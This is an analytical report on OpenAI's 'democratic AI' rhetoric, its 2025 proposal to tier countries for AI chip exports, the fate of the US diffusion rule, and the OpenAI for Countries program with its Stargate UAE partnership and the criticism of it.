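# OpenAI's "democratic AI" framing and the OpenAI for Countries program

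## July 2024 to January 2025: how OpenAI defined "democratic AI"

"Democratic AI" is OpenAI's term for artificial intelligence that meets a set of principles the company chose itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, brought the term into US policy debate in July 2024 as the opposite of "authoritarian AI". OpenAI has since used it in arguing for particular US trade rules and, from May 2025, in offering governments data centers and localized versions of ChatGPT through a program called OpenAI for Countries. The company did not define the term in writing until January 2025.

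### Background

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now earns its money by selling access to its AI models. By January 2025 it counted more than 300 million users.

Training and running such models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which sit in data centers. In *Infrastructure is destiny in the AI era*, an opinion piece for The Hill, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described these centers as sprawling campuses that consume huge amounts of electricity. A government that expects AI to matter for its economy and its army therefore has reason to want chips and data centers on its own soil, or at least a dependable supply from a friendly country.

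Export controls require sellers to get a license before sending certain goods to certain countries. Because American firms design most of the leading AI chips, these controls let the US government influence who can build large AI systems. Since 2022, it has used them mainly to keep advanced chips from China.

Stargate is a project to build AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI and its partners said in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 21, 2025) that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi.

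### Altman's op-ed

Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He described one future in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits widely, and another in which states or movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their own power. He wrote that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's public plan to lead the field by 2030. If authoritarian states got ahead, he predicted, they would force American and other companies to share user data, and would develop new ways to spy on their citizens and new cyberweapons to use against other countries. He did not explain how a technical lead would let China force American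 companies to share data.

He then set out four tasks, which Axios reported alongside an interview with him. On security, he wanted AI companies to build better defenses against hackers who might steal training data or model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. He wanted the government to work with the companies to develop those defenses quickly. On infrastructure, he asked policymakers to help build far more data centers and power plants. He cited the early laying of fiber-optic and coaxial cable as a precedent, which he said kept the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades.

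Under the heading "commercial diplomacy", Altman asked Washington to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries built AI systems, and which chips, training data and code their data centers could hold. He also wanted developers in partner countries to have ready access to open-source models. He said the contest was also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds", a line that the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood copied into his notes. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* points out that a policy of controls for rivals and active exports to friends also fairly describes OpenAI's market.

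The remaining task was to set global norms. Altman suggested that the United States help create an international body for AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, or ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. He also proposed an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity. Lockwood recorded that it would be open to those "committed to abiding by democratic AI protocols". No such protocols existed, and Altman did not say what they should contain. He was already proposing, in outline, to trade computing power for a promise about democratic AI, and OpenAI built on that idea in March 2025 when it proposed ranking countries by their commitment.

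In the op-ed, Altman treated AI as "democratic" mostly because of who had built it. He wrote that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to do research and build. In this usage, a model is democratic if a US company built it, whatever its owner or users do with it.

### First reactions

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for AI safety requirements, responded the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety component "vaporware", a term for software that a company advertises but never ships. He said Altman was asking for investments that would benefit his own business and proposed no immediate regulation, only a vague international organization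 at some distant date.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found a "general undertone" in the op-ed that the government should trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that Altman was presenting AI as a national champion to win subsidies, as every emerging technology sector does.

The self-regulation reading is an inference from tone, and it is not entirely right. Altman did ask for some regulation to be spelled out, namely export controls and investment rules. But those rules govern who may obtain or own American technology. None of the four tasks would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it or to withhold one that failed, and Green-Lowe's complaint is hard to rebut on that point.

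Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, objected to the two futures themselves. Werner argued that if Chinese leaders read in American op-eds that whoever falls behind in AI will live under the winner's terms, and believe it, they have reason to speed up, which would confirm the American fear. The article accepted that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, but proposed cooperation that included access to advanced models on secure hardware. Werner also noted that Altman often used "we" to mean both the United States and himself, which made a partnership between the government and companies like his look like the only answer to the question in his title.

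### Autumn 2024: the term in use, without a definition

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (September 2024) has "Democratic AI" in its subtitle but does not define the term. The paper consists mostly of estimates of what a very large data center would do for jobs and output in twelve US states. It reuses Altman's sentence about two futures, except that the "nations or movements" with other values become "China and other nations".

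They also wrote that an estimated $175 billion waiting in global infrastructure funds would go either to US-backed projects or to Chinese-backed ones that strengthen autocratic power. According to a footnote, the figure covers infrastructure funds that focus on energy, renewable energy, telecommunications or utilities. Fund managers could therefore put the money into power lines, phone networks or wind farms instead of AI, so in this case there was a third option. By January OpenAI was describing the same $175 billion as "awaiting investment in AI projects", which the footnote does not support.

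In October OpenAI (2024) published a statement on national security work that came closer to the ordinary sense of "democratic". The company said that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights, and that government uses of AI should be subject to oversight. A month later, in its infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI (2024) proposed a compact on AI among the countries of the Western Hemisphere that might grow into a global network of US allies and partners. As an example of how the network could grow, it described the United Arab Emirates and its Gulf neighbors establishing AI data centers "with appropriate measures to safeguard technology". The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, but OpenAI attached no condition about how its partners govern. It did not list any principles until two months later.

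### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI finally defined "democratic AI" in *AI in America* (2025), a 15-page document usually called the Economic Blueprint, which it released on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) said the document was meant to extend American leadership in AI, ensure fair access and drive growth. Lehane's foreword compares AI to the automobile. He wrote that Britain stunted its car industry with an 1865 law that made someone walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, while American governments built roads.

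The requests that follow are more specific than the op-ed's. OpenAI asks the federal government to create a voluntary channel through which AI companies can test their models with national security agencies. Companies that take part would in return be exempt from state laws on the same kinds of risk. OpenAI also wants export policy to let US companies share their most capable models with allies and partners, and to limit what adversaries can get. The op-ed's compact is now a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partner nations, and the Gulf is no longer mentioned by name. Members would have easier access to capital and supply chains and would agree to common security standards.

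In the United States, OpenAI wanted special zones with faster permits for power plants and other AI infrastructure, and assurance that models could keep learning from publicly available material. Because private money might not be enough, it also asked for federal "backstops," through which the government could improve new projects' credit or promise to buy their output. It also asked that AI companies be required to provide computing power to public universities.

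In *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, Reed Albergotti (2025) thought the proposals made practical sense, because a better power grid is worth having even if AI disappoints. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz detested the rhetoric but agreed with most of the requests. He objected to exempting companies from state law in exchange for voluntary testing. He argued that a company could use the arrangement to avoid other requirements and ignore it when inconvenient, and that its stated aim was to support companies' safeguards, with no way to judge whether a model was fit for release. The blueprint's text supports both points, though the exemption would cover only risks that the security agencies handle. Mowshowitz also suspected that the compact was there "to allow Altman to build in the UAE". Four months later, OpenAI announced a data center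 project in Abu Dhabi.

### The three principles

Democratic AI, according to OpenAI, takes its shape from "the values the US has always stood for", and the Blueprint names three:

- a free market with free and fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct OpenAI's tools as they see fit, so long as they follow "clear, common-sense standards" of safety and answer for it when they do not;
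- preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

OpenAI introduced the list with the word "including," which allows for other values, but it added none when Lehane (2025) repeated the list in a submission to the White House that March.

Read literally, the competition principle would forbid a state monopoly on AI services, or a law that shuts out rivals to protect a favored firm. It contains no exception for geopolitical rivals, but OpenAI almost immediately made trade proposals that needed one. *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), by internet policy scholars at the Internet Governance Project, points out that OpenAI praises free markets in its March submission and then asks for restrictions on Chinese competitors, including bans on Chinese models. The paper also accuses OpenAI of asking the government to control which applications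 citizens may use. That overstates the proposal, since Lehane listed the ban among possible security requirements for data centers that hold American technology. He argued that Chinese law requires the Chinese developer DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. The Internet Governance Project objects that OpenAI conflates DeepSeek's model, which users can download and modify, with the company's app, which it distributes from China.

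The users' freedom principle seems to stop a government from dictating what people may ask a chatbot, but how far depends on the standards, and the Blueprint does not settle who writes them. A ministry that censors political speech could call its rules common sense. Lehane's March version adds the word "technical" before "standards", which makes that harder to argue.

Only the principle on government power deals directly with how a state behaves. It would forbid using AI to track dissidents, for instance, or to launch cyberattacks meant to bully a neighbor. But it covers only the use of AI, so a government that jails journalists without AI's help does not breach it. The clause on threats is also less strict than it looks, because OpenAI's October statement said that AI can help "deter adversaries", and deterrence works by threatening them. OpenAI presumably meant to separate defense from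 coercion, but it did not explain the difference.

None of the three criteria requires elections, independent courts or a free press. A monarchy that opened its market to AI companies, let residents use ChatGPT freely and kept AI out of its police work would meet all of them. An elected government that gave one national company a monopoly on AI services would fail the competition criterion.

The narrow definition has a reasonable defense, since the principles describe a technology and its uses, and a software company is in no position to demand that other countries rewrite their constitutions. But compliance is hard to check. Citizens usually learn that their government has turned a surveillance tool on them because a reporter finds out, a court orders disclosure or an opposition party asks questions. Where those institutions are missing, the public has only the government's word that it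 is keeping its promise not to amass power through AI. OpenAI came closer to acknowledging this in its later principles for national security partnerships, where it offers to help democratic oversight institutions scrutinize how public agencies use AI.

### What "democratic" meant in 2023

OpenAI had earlier used "democratic" in a different sense. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants from OpenAI's nonprofit arm for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide by transparent means. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The announcement says of how models should behave, "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions."

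In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the results did not bind it and reported that it had picked the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. Some findings showed why taking instructions from the public would be difficult. Many teams saw opinions shift from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. More encouragingly, one team's process produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that each won over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team had two members when VentureBeat published *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

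The two senses are compatible in principle, since the grants concerned how models behave and the Blueprint concerns markets and states. But the 2023 definition was about who decides, and the three principles, which OpenAI derived from one country's values, do not address that. One question OpenAI had offered grant applicants was whether an assistant's answers on LGBTQ rights and women's rights should change with the user's location or culture. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a representative public to deliberate on that question, while the 2025 principles leave it to developers, users and whoever sets the standards.

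## March 2025: the proposal to rank countries by commitment to democratic AI

The Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, the day OpenAI released its Economic Blueprint. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Two months later OpenAI proposed keeping the rule's three tiers of countries but changing how the government sorted them. Under its plan, a country that was not a US ally could reach the top tier by committing to democratic AI and showing that it was unlikely to let American chips leak to others.

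### The AI diffusion rule

In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls beyond China by requiring licenses for several more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese organizations would rent computing power abroad or build data centers there through shell companies. In *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) describes licenses that took months to negotiate and officials who wanted a standard procedure instead.

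The diffusion rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, then eased the requirement according to the country's tier. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists the members. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. They could import the chips practically without limit. Tier 3 was Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and officials would by default deny licenses for sales to them.

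All other countries were in Tier 2, including India and many NATO members. The tier ranged "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it, so the administration was clearly not sorting countries by their form of government.

Each Tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for the years 2025 to 2027. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training, scores about 15,800, so a country could import roughly 50,000 of them. A government that gave Washington acceptable assurances about protecting the chips could get up to twice as many.

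Companies had ways around the caps. A single buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without using up any of its country's allowance. A large US cloud company with security approval could build in most of the world if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company based in Tier 2 could apply for a larger allowance of its own, but Winter-Levy notes that it would have to give assurances that it would not use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. The Biden administration therefore already had a condition on how buyers used AI, though it applied to individual companies, and officials would have had an application to check.

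Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, called the rule by far the worst government technology idea in history, and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Companies argued that the caps would send Tier 2 buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Biden officials replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for export.

### OpenAI's submission and its two markets

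The Trump administration inherited the rule before companies had to comply with it. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and OpenAI replied on March 13. In the chapter on export controls, Lehane argued that the government should make sure that as much of the world as possible builds on "democratic infrastructure", as well as keep technology from China. The document calls this goal of spreading democratic infrastructure "winning diffusion".

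Lehane borrowed two terms from business planning. A company's total addressable market is all the demand for its kind of product, and its serviceable addressable market is the part it can realistically reach. In Lehane's version, the total market is the whole world except China "and its few allies", and the serviceable market is the countries that prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". He argued that Washington should help as many of those countries as possible commit to doing so, which includes a commitment to use AI in line with democratic principles.

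These definitions conflate preferring American suppliers with being committed to democracy. A government can choose American suppliers for their price or quality without giving its citizens any new freedoms. Lehane also wrote "American rails", apparently to mean "democratic rails". The principles would be those "set out by the US government", although the submission offers OpenAI's own three as a starting point. A later administration could rewrite them, so a country's standing would depend on who held office in Washington.

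### The three tiers OpenAI proposed

The submission contains two versions of the test for Tier I. The shorter version covers countries that show their commitment to the principles by using AI to "promote more freedoms for their citizens". The longer version admits American allies without mentioning a commitment. Any other country would need both a commitment and a relatively low risk that American chips would leak from it to countries outside Tier I.

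For Tier I countries, OpenAI wanted the US government to abolish the caps on computing power and keep existing license exceptions for technical collaboration with allies. It also wanted any controls on model weights to leave American companies room to deploy their models abroad. In return, Washington would encourage regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies and would coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Lehane said openly that the commercial aim was to "maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share".

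He then listed security requirements that could apply to data centers in Tier I:

- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and no Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks;
- corporate control by companies based in Tier I countries;
- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, and no use of the data centers for military or intelligence missions of those countries or of human rights violators;
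- up-to-date controls on cybersecurity, model weights and staff, ideally the same across Tier I.

The reference to human rights violators is the only item on the list that concerns how a state treats people, and Lehane did not define the term. If the host government could count as a violator, the clause would be a serious restriction, because it would keep a repressive state's own intelligence services out of the data center. If the term covers only outsiders, the clause would not restrict the host. Neither reading covers ordinary policing or censorship.

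Tier II would contain "only" countries with a history of failing to stop the diversion of chips or other American technology to Tier III. Buyers there could still import advanced chips if they met the Tier I security requirements and added stronger corporate governance and technical protections. Lehane's example was hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip that could, for instance, confirm its location. Since the Tier I requirements might include control by a company from a Tier I country, a Tier II country's own firm might have been unable to run a data center with those chips, whereas the Biden rule would have let it apply.

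A Tier II country could move up by adopting democratic AI principles and managing diversion better. The United States would help it strengthen its security programs, build closer economic ties with it and set up a "transparent process" to judge when it was ready.

Tier III countries would have no access to democratic AI systems. Lehane first described this group as China and "a small cohort" of countries aligned with its Communist Party, then as China and every other country under a US arms embargo. These descriptions don't match, because the embargo list in the diffusion rule included Haiti, Iraq and Somalia, whose governments are not obviously aligned with Beijing. OpenAI also suggested widening the controls to cover more of the chips used to run models at scale.

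The Biden rule capped most countries by default, exempting the 18 that Washington had picked. OpenAI's plan would have dropped that default and tightened controls on countries that had let technology leak. Poland, which was capped under the Biden rule despite being a NATO ally, would have had its cap removed. Because these controls are meant to prevent diversion, a record of diversion is a sensible reason to restrict a country.

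### Three hypothetical countries

The weakness of the plan shows when it has to place countries that differ in both their politics and their export records.

The two definitions conflict if a US ally uses AI to watch journalists. The longer one puts that country in Tier I, because allies do not need to make a commitment, but the shorter one should exclude it. Lehane did not say which definition takes priority or what counts as an ally. A US ally is not necessarily a democracy, since the United States gives the formal status of "major non-NATO ally" to Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar, among others.

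A democracy with free elections and a free press would still go into Tier II if its customs service had repeatedly let smugglers send chips on to China. That is defensible as export policy, since a smuggled chip is just as useful to the Chinese army whichever country it passed through. But the placement has nothing to do with how democratic the country is or how democratically it uses AI.

An absolute monarchy that has a clean export record and is neither under an arms embargo nor aligned with China qualifies for Tier I if it commits to democratic AI principles, none of which requires elections. If it declines to commit, there is no tier for it, because Tier II is only for countries with a history of diversion and Tier III is only for countries under an arms embargo or aligned with China. A democracy outside the US alliance system that declined would be in the same position.

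The gap exists because entry to Tier I depends largely on what a government promises about its use of AI, while entry to Tier II depends on what has happened to chips in the past. OpenAI may have assumed that every government outside Tier III would be willing to sign, which is plausible because signing would require little of them and would bring unlimited chips. But if almost any government would sign, the promise does little to distinguish those that mean it from those that do not.

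Someone would then have to check, but the submission doesn't say who. The "transparent process" is for countries trying to leave Tier II, so our monarchy, with its clean record, would never go through it. Lehane also described how a country could rise to Tier I but not how it could lose that status. Diversion leaves physical evidence, such as shipping records or empty server racks, but a government that uses a chatbot's logs to find its critics leaves much less for a foreign official to inspect.

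### What rival companies asked for

OpenAI's competitors argued mainly over the size of the caps and the burden of compliance. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had praised the diffusion rule's approach in The Wall Street Journal, and its submission to the White House asked officials to consider lowering the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could import without a license. Google told the White House that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on US cloud providers. Microsoft objected to the Tier 2 caps, and its president, Brad Smith, said they would push American allies toward China. OpenAI's position on the caps was close to Microsoft's, but none of the other three companies proposed letting countries into the top tier for pledging to use AI democratically.

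### What the government did

The Trump administration abandoned the tiers on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule. The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department promised a replacement.

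The same release announced guidance on preventing diversion and on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that, under the Huawei guidance, using the chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. This was close to the global ban OpenAI had asked for, but the US government declared it alone instead of negotiating it with other countries.

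The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on July 23. Its export section calls for selling American AI to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warns that countries would otherwise turn to rivals. The Commerce and State Departments were to work with industry on "full-stack" packages, which MeriTalk reported combine hardware, models, software, applications and standards. A federal export program later grew out of this idea. The plan also proposes enforcing chip controls more strictly, including with features that verify a chip's location, and pressing allies to adopt matching restrictions.

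Much of this resembles OpenAI's submission. The caps were gone, the government had adopted export promotion as policy, and officials were looking at hardware protections against diversion. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and other companies had asked for some of the same things. The plan left out the idea most particular to OpenAI. Under the export section, buyers are asked to meet American security requirements and standards, but access does not depend on a promise to use AI democratically.

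The diffusion rule remained for another year and a half. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the order not to enforce it was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. Commerce had meanwhile drafted a new regulation requiring US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

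The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the old rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government kept one of the old rule's license exceptions, for chip manufacturing. OpenAI had said in 2025 that this exception was worth keeping. The new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The Commerce Department chose these five countries because it considered their risk of diversion higher than normal. Brazil gets no advantage from being a democracy under this rule, as in OpenAI's Tier II.

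## May 2025 onward: the OpenAI for Countries offer, Stargate UAE and the dispute over it

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, its program for offering technology to governments, on May 7, 2025, while US export rules were still unsettled. The Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule six days later. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI named the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, as the program's first partner.

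### What OpenAI offered

In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many countries wanted "their own Stargates". It offered them:

- help with building data centers on their own soil, so that their data could stay there;
- a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services;
- security and safety controls that OpenAI would keep strengthening as its models improved;
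- a national start-up fund, with money from local investors and from OpenAI.

Partner countries would in turn invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase, all coordinated with the US government. Washington has power over exports, so OpenAI would work with it to determine where the technology could go, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*.

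The announcement repeats the three principles of democratic AI in shorter form. In January OpenAI objected to governments using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states, but in May it mentioned only "government use of AI to amass control". It also left out the safety standards that had limited users' freedom in the earlier version. OpenAI called the principles examples, so it may have left these details out to save space.

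OpenAI's requirements for partners changed more. In March it had wanted countries outside the US alliance system to commit to democratic principles before they could import chips freely. The May offer was open to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". OpenAI did not ask them to sign anything about how they would use AI, and it did not say what it would do if a partner used ChatGPT against its own citizens. Lehane told Axios that the company wanted to protect individual freedoms and that the deals would not follow a single template.

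### What OpenAI kept for itself

Ten days later OpenAI added a short paper on security, in which it gave the program three aims: to keep its lead in technology, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The third aim would allow a partner to have a Stargate, but only one less advanced than the best in America.

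OpenAI also kept control of the models. Nobody may access its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval, and it monitors the people who have access. It assesses the risks each time it deploys a new model, and it warned that under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, some advanced models might be too dangerous to deploy in certain locations.

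Under these terms, a government can keep a data center and its data within its borders, but it does not control the model that processes the data. A health ministry that wanted its own engineers to examine the model answering patients' questions would need OpenAI's permission. This is a limited kind of sovereignty, although the protections are reasonable for a company that fears theft.

The paper covers spies, disloyal staff and dangerous capabilities, but it has no procedure for checking what a partner government does with a model. OpenAI could enforce one by withholding the next model from a government that broke the rules.

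### The deal in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to cover 10 square miles and hold 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned as the first part of the campus.

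According to the partners' joint press release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. SoftBank is a partner without a stated task. The companies expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

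Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, as Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the arrangement "dual investments" but gives no amount for the American sites. The UAE, OpenAI's first partner country, was already helping to fund Stargate through MGX, an early investor in the project.

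In a separate agreement between the two governments, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both sides said they would tighten checks on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. According to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. These commitments concern who may obtain the technology and don't address how the Emirati government treats its citizens.

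The United States did not approve chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain until November 19, 2025, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By about May 2026, the UAE said that a first batch had arrived, Wccftech reported in *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

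The chips allowed under that license would not fill even the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the research group's data center directory, puts this first part's computing power at about 253,000 H100 chips. Each of G42's 35,000 chips would have to match about seven H100s, which a GB300 cannot do. But Epoch AI also cites reports that the export agreements may let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, so the limit on G42's first license may not have delayed the project.

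OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". Some readers took this to mean a free subscription for everyone, and *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, carried a report that an enhanced version would be free across the country. On its own page, OpenAI promises only that people throughout the UAE will be able to access its technology. They could already use ChatGPT, so it is unclear what the promise added. OpenAI's later work there has been through institutions. For example, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported in November a five-year agreement to supply Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

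### War, redesign and the first 200 megawatts

In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. The video showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war.

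In September, Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the UAE was quietly changing its plans and would probably build a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground, instead of a single campus. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, and were adding air defenses and electronic jamming to the design. Stargate UAE would go ahead with some extra protection, so the changes would mostly affect the other 4 gigawatts.

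Reuters relied on six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. It could not establish what the changes would cost or whether they would cause delays. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review, which is compatible with the report. OpenAI said it was making "good progress".

It is unclear whether the first 200 megawatts are running. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 workers were on site at the time, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). In mid-September 2026 Reuters still described the capacity as due later in the year. On November 18 Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no power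 in use and 200 megawatts expected in December.

Epoch AI's forecast deserves some caution, because its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war. As of December 5, 2026, there is no public report that the cluster has opened. It has probably missed Al Mubarak's target but could still meet OpenAI's original target of 2026. Stanciuc says OpenAI's models already run on chips inside the UAE for a government pilot, but does not name the data centers.

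### The case against this partner

Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates the UAE "Not Free". The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* argues that OpenAI is strengthening such a government while claiming to export freedom. It reports that the UAE already uses AI surveillance, facial recognition databases and tools for monitoring critics and activists.

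The article does not identify these systems or connect them to G42 or OpenAI. The link to Stargate UAE is Sheikh Tahnoon, who is responsible for national security and controls G42, the company building the cluster. This does not prove that anyone has used OpenAI's models for surveillance, but it makes G42 a poor safeguard against such use. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the project would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the most advanced AI models. That presumably includes the police and the security services.

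Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to the idea that serving a government amounts to serving its people. "You can't conflate governments and humans," she told The Preamble. Duffy argued that a company that supplies AI to a state that does not protect free expression helps that state consolidate control. This is a particular problem for the localized ChatGPT, because a government that asks for "culturally appropriate" answers may also want fewer answers about dissent.

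The same article cites Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who argues that automated policing removes a check on rulers. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, as they did during South Korea's failed coup, but a machine would not refuse. The article also cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* which found that unrest declined in cities after they adopted AI surveillance. This evidence is about cameras and police machines, so it applies to Stargate UAE only if the government uses the cluster for surveillance or policing, which nobody has shown.

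American security officials worried instead about the UAE's close ties to China. Washington had restricted technology exports to the country because of those ties, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that some China hawks also raised national security concerns about the new Gulf deals. Neither article mentions any chips going from the UAE to China. But the absence of such transfers would tell us little so far, since Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the country had only a "couple of thousand" chips. It would tell us more once tens of thousands arrive.

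Critics also doubt that the word "democratic" means much. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, called the program a branding effort ten days before OpenAI announced Stargate UAE. He cited Altman's May 8 Senate testimony that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning everything from American chips to services like ChatGPT. He also questioned whether working closely with the US government is a good way to promote democracy when, in his view, it is faltering in the United States.

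OpenAI's phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI" fits Hendrix's reading, although a company can use a word to sell things and still mean it. If OpenAI means it, it should turn away customers who fail its principles. Its decision to start with the UAE is better evidence for Hendrix's reading than he had when he wrote.

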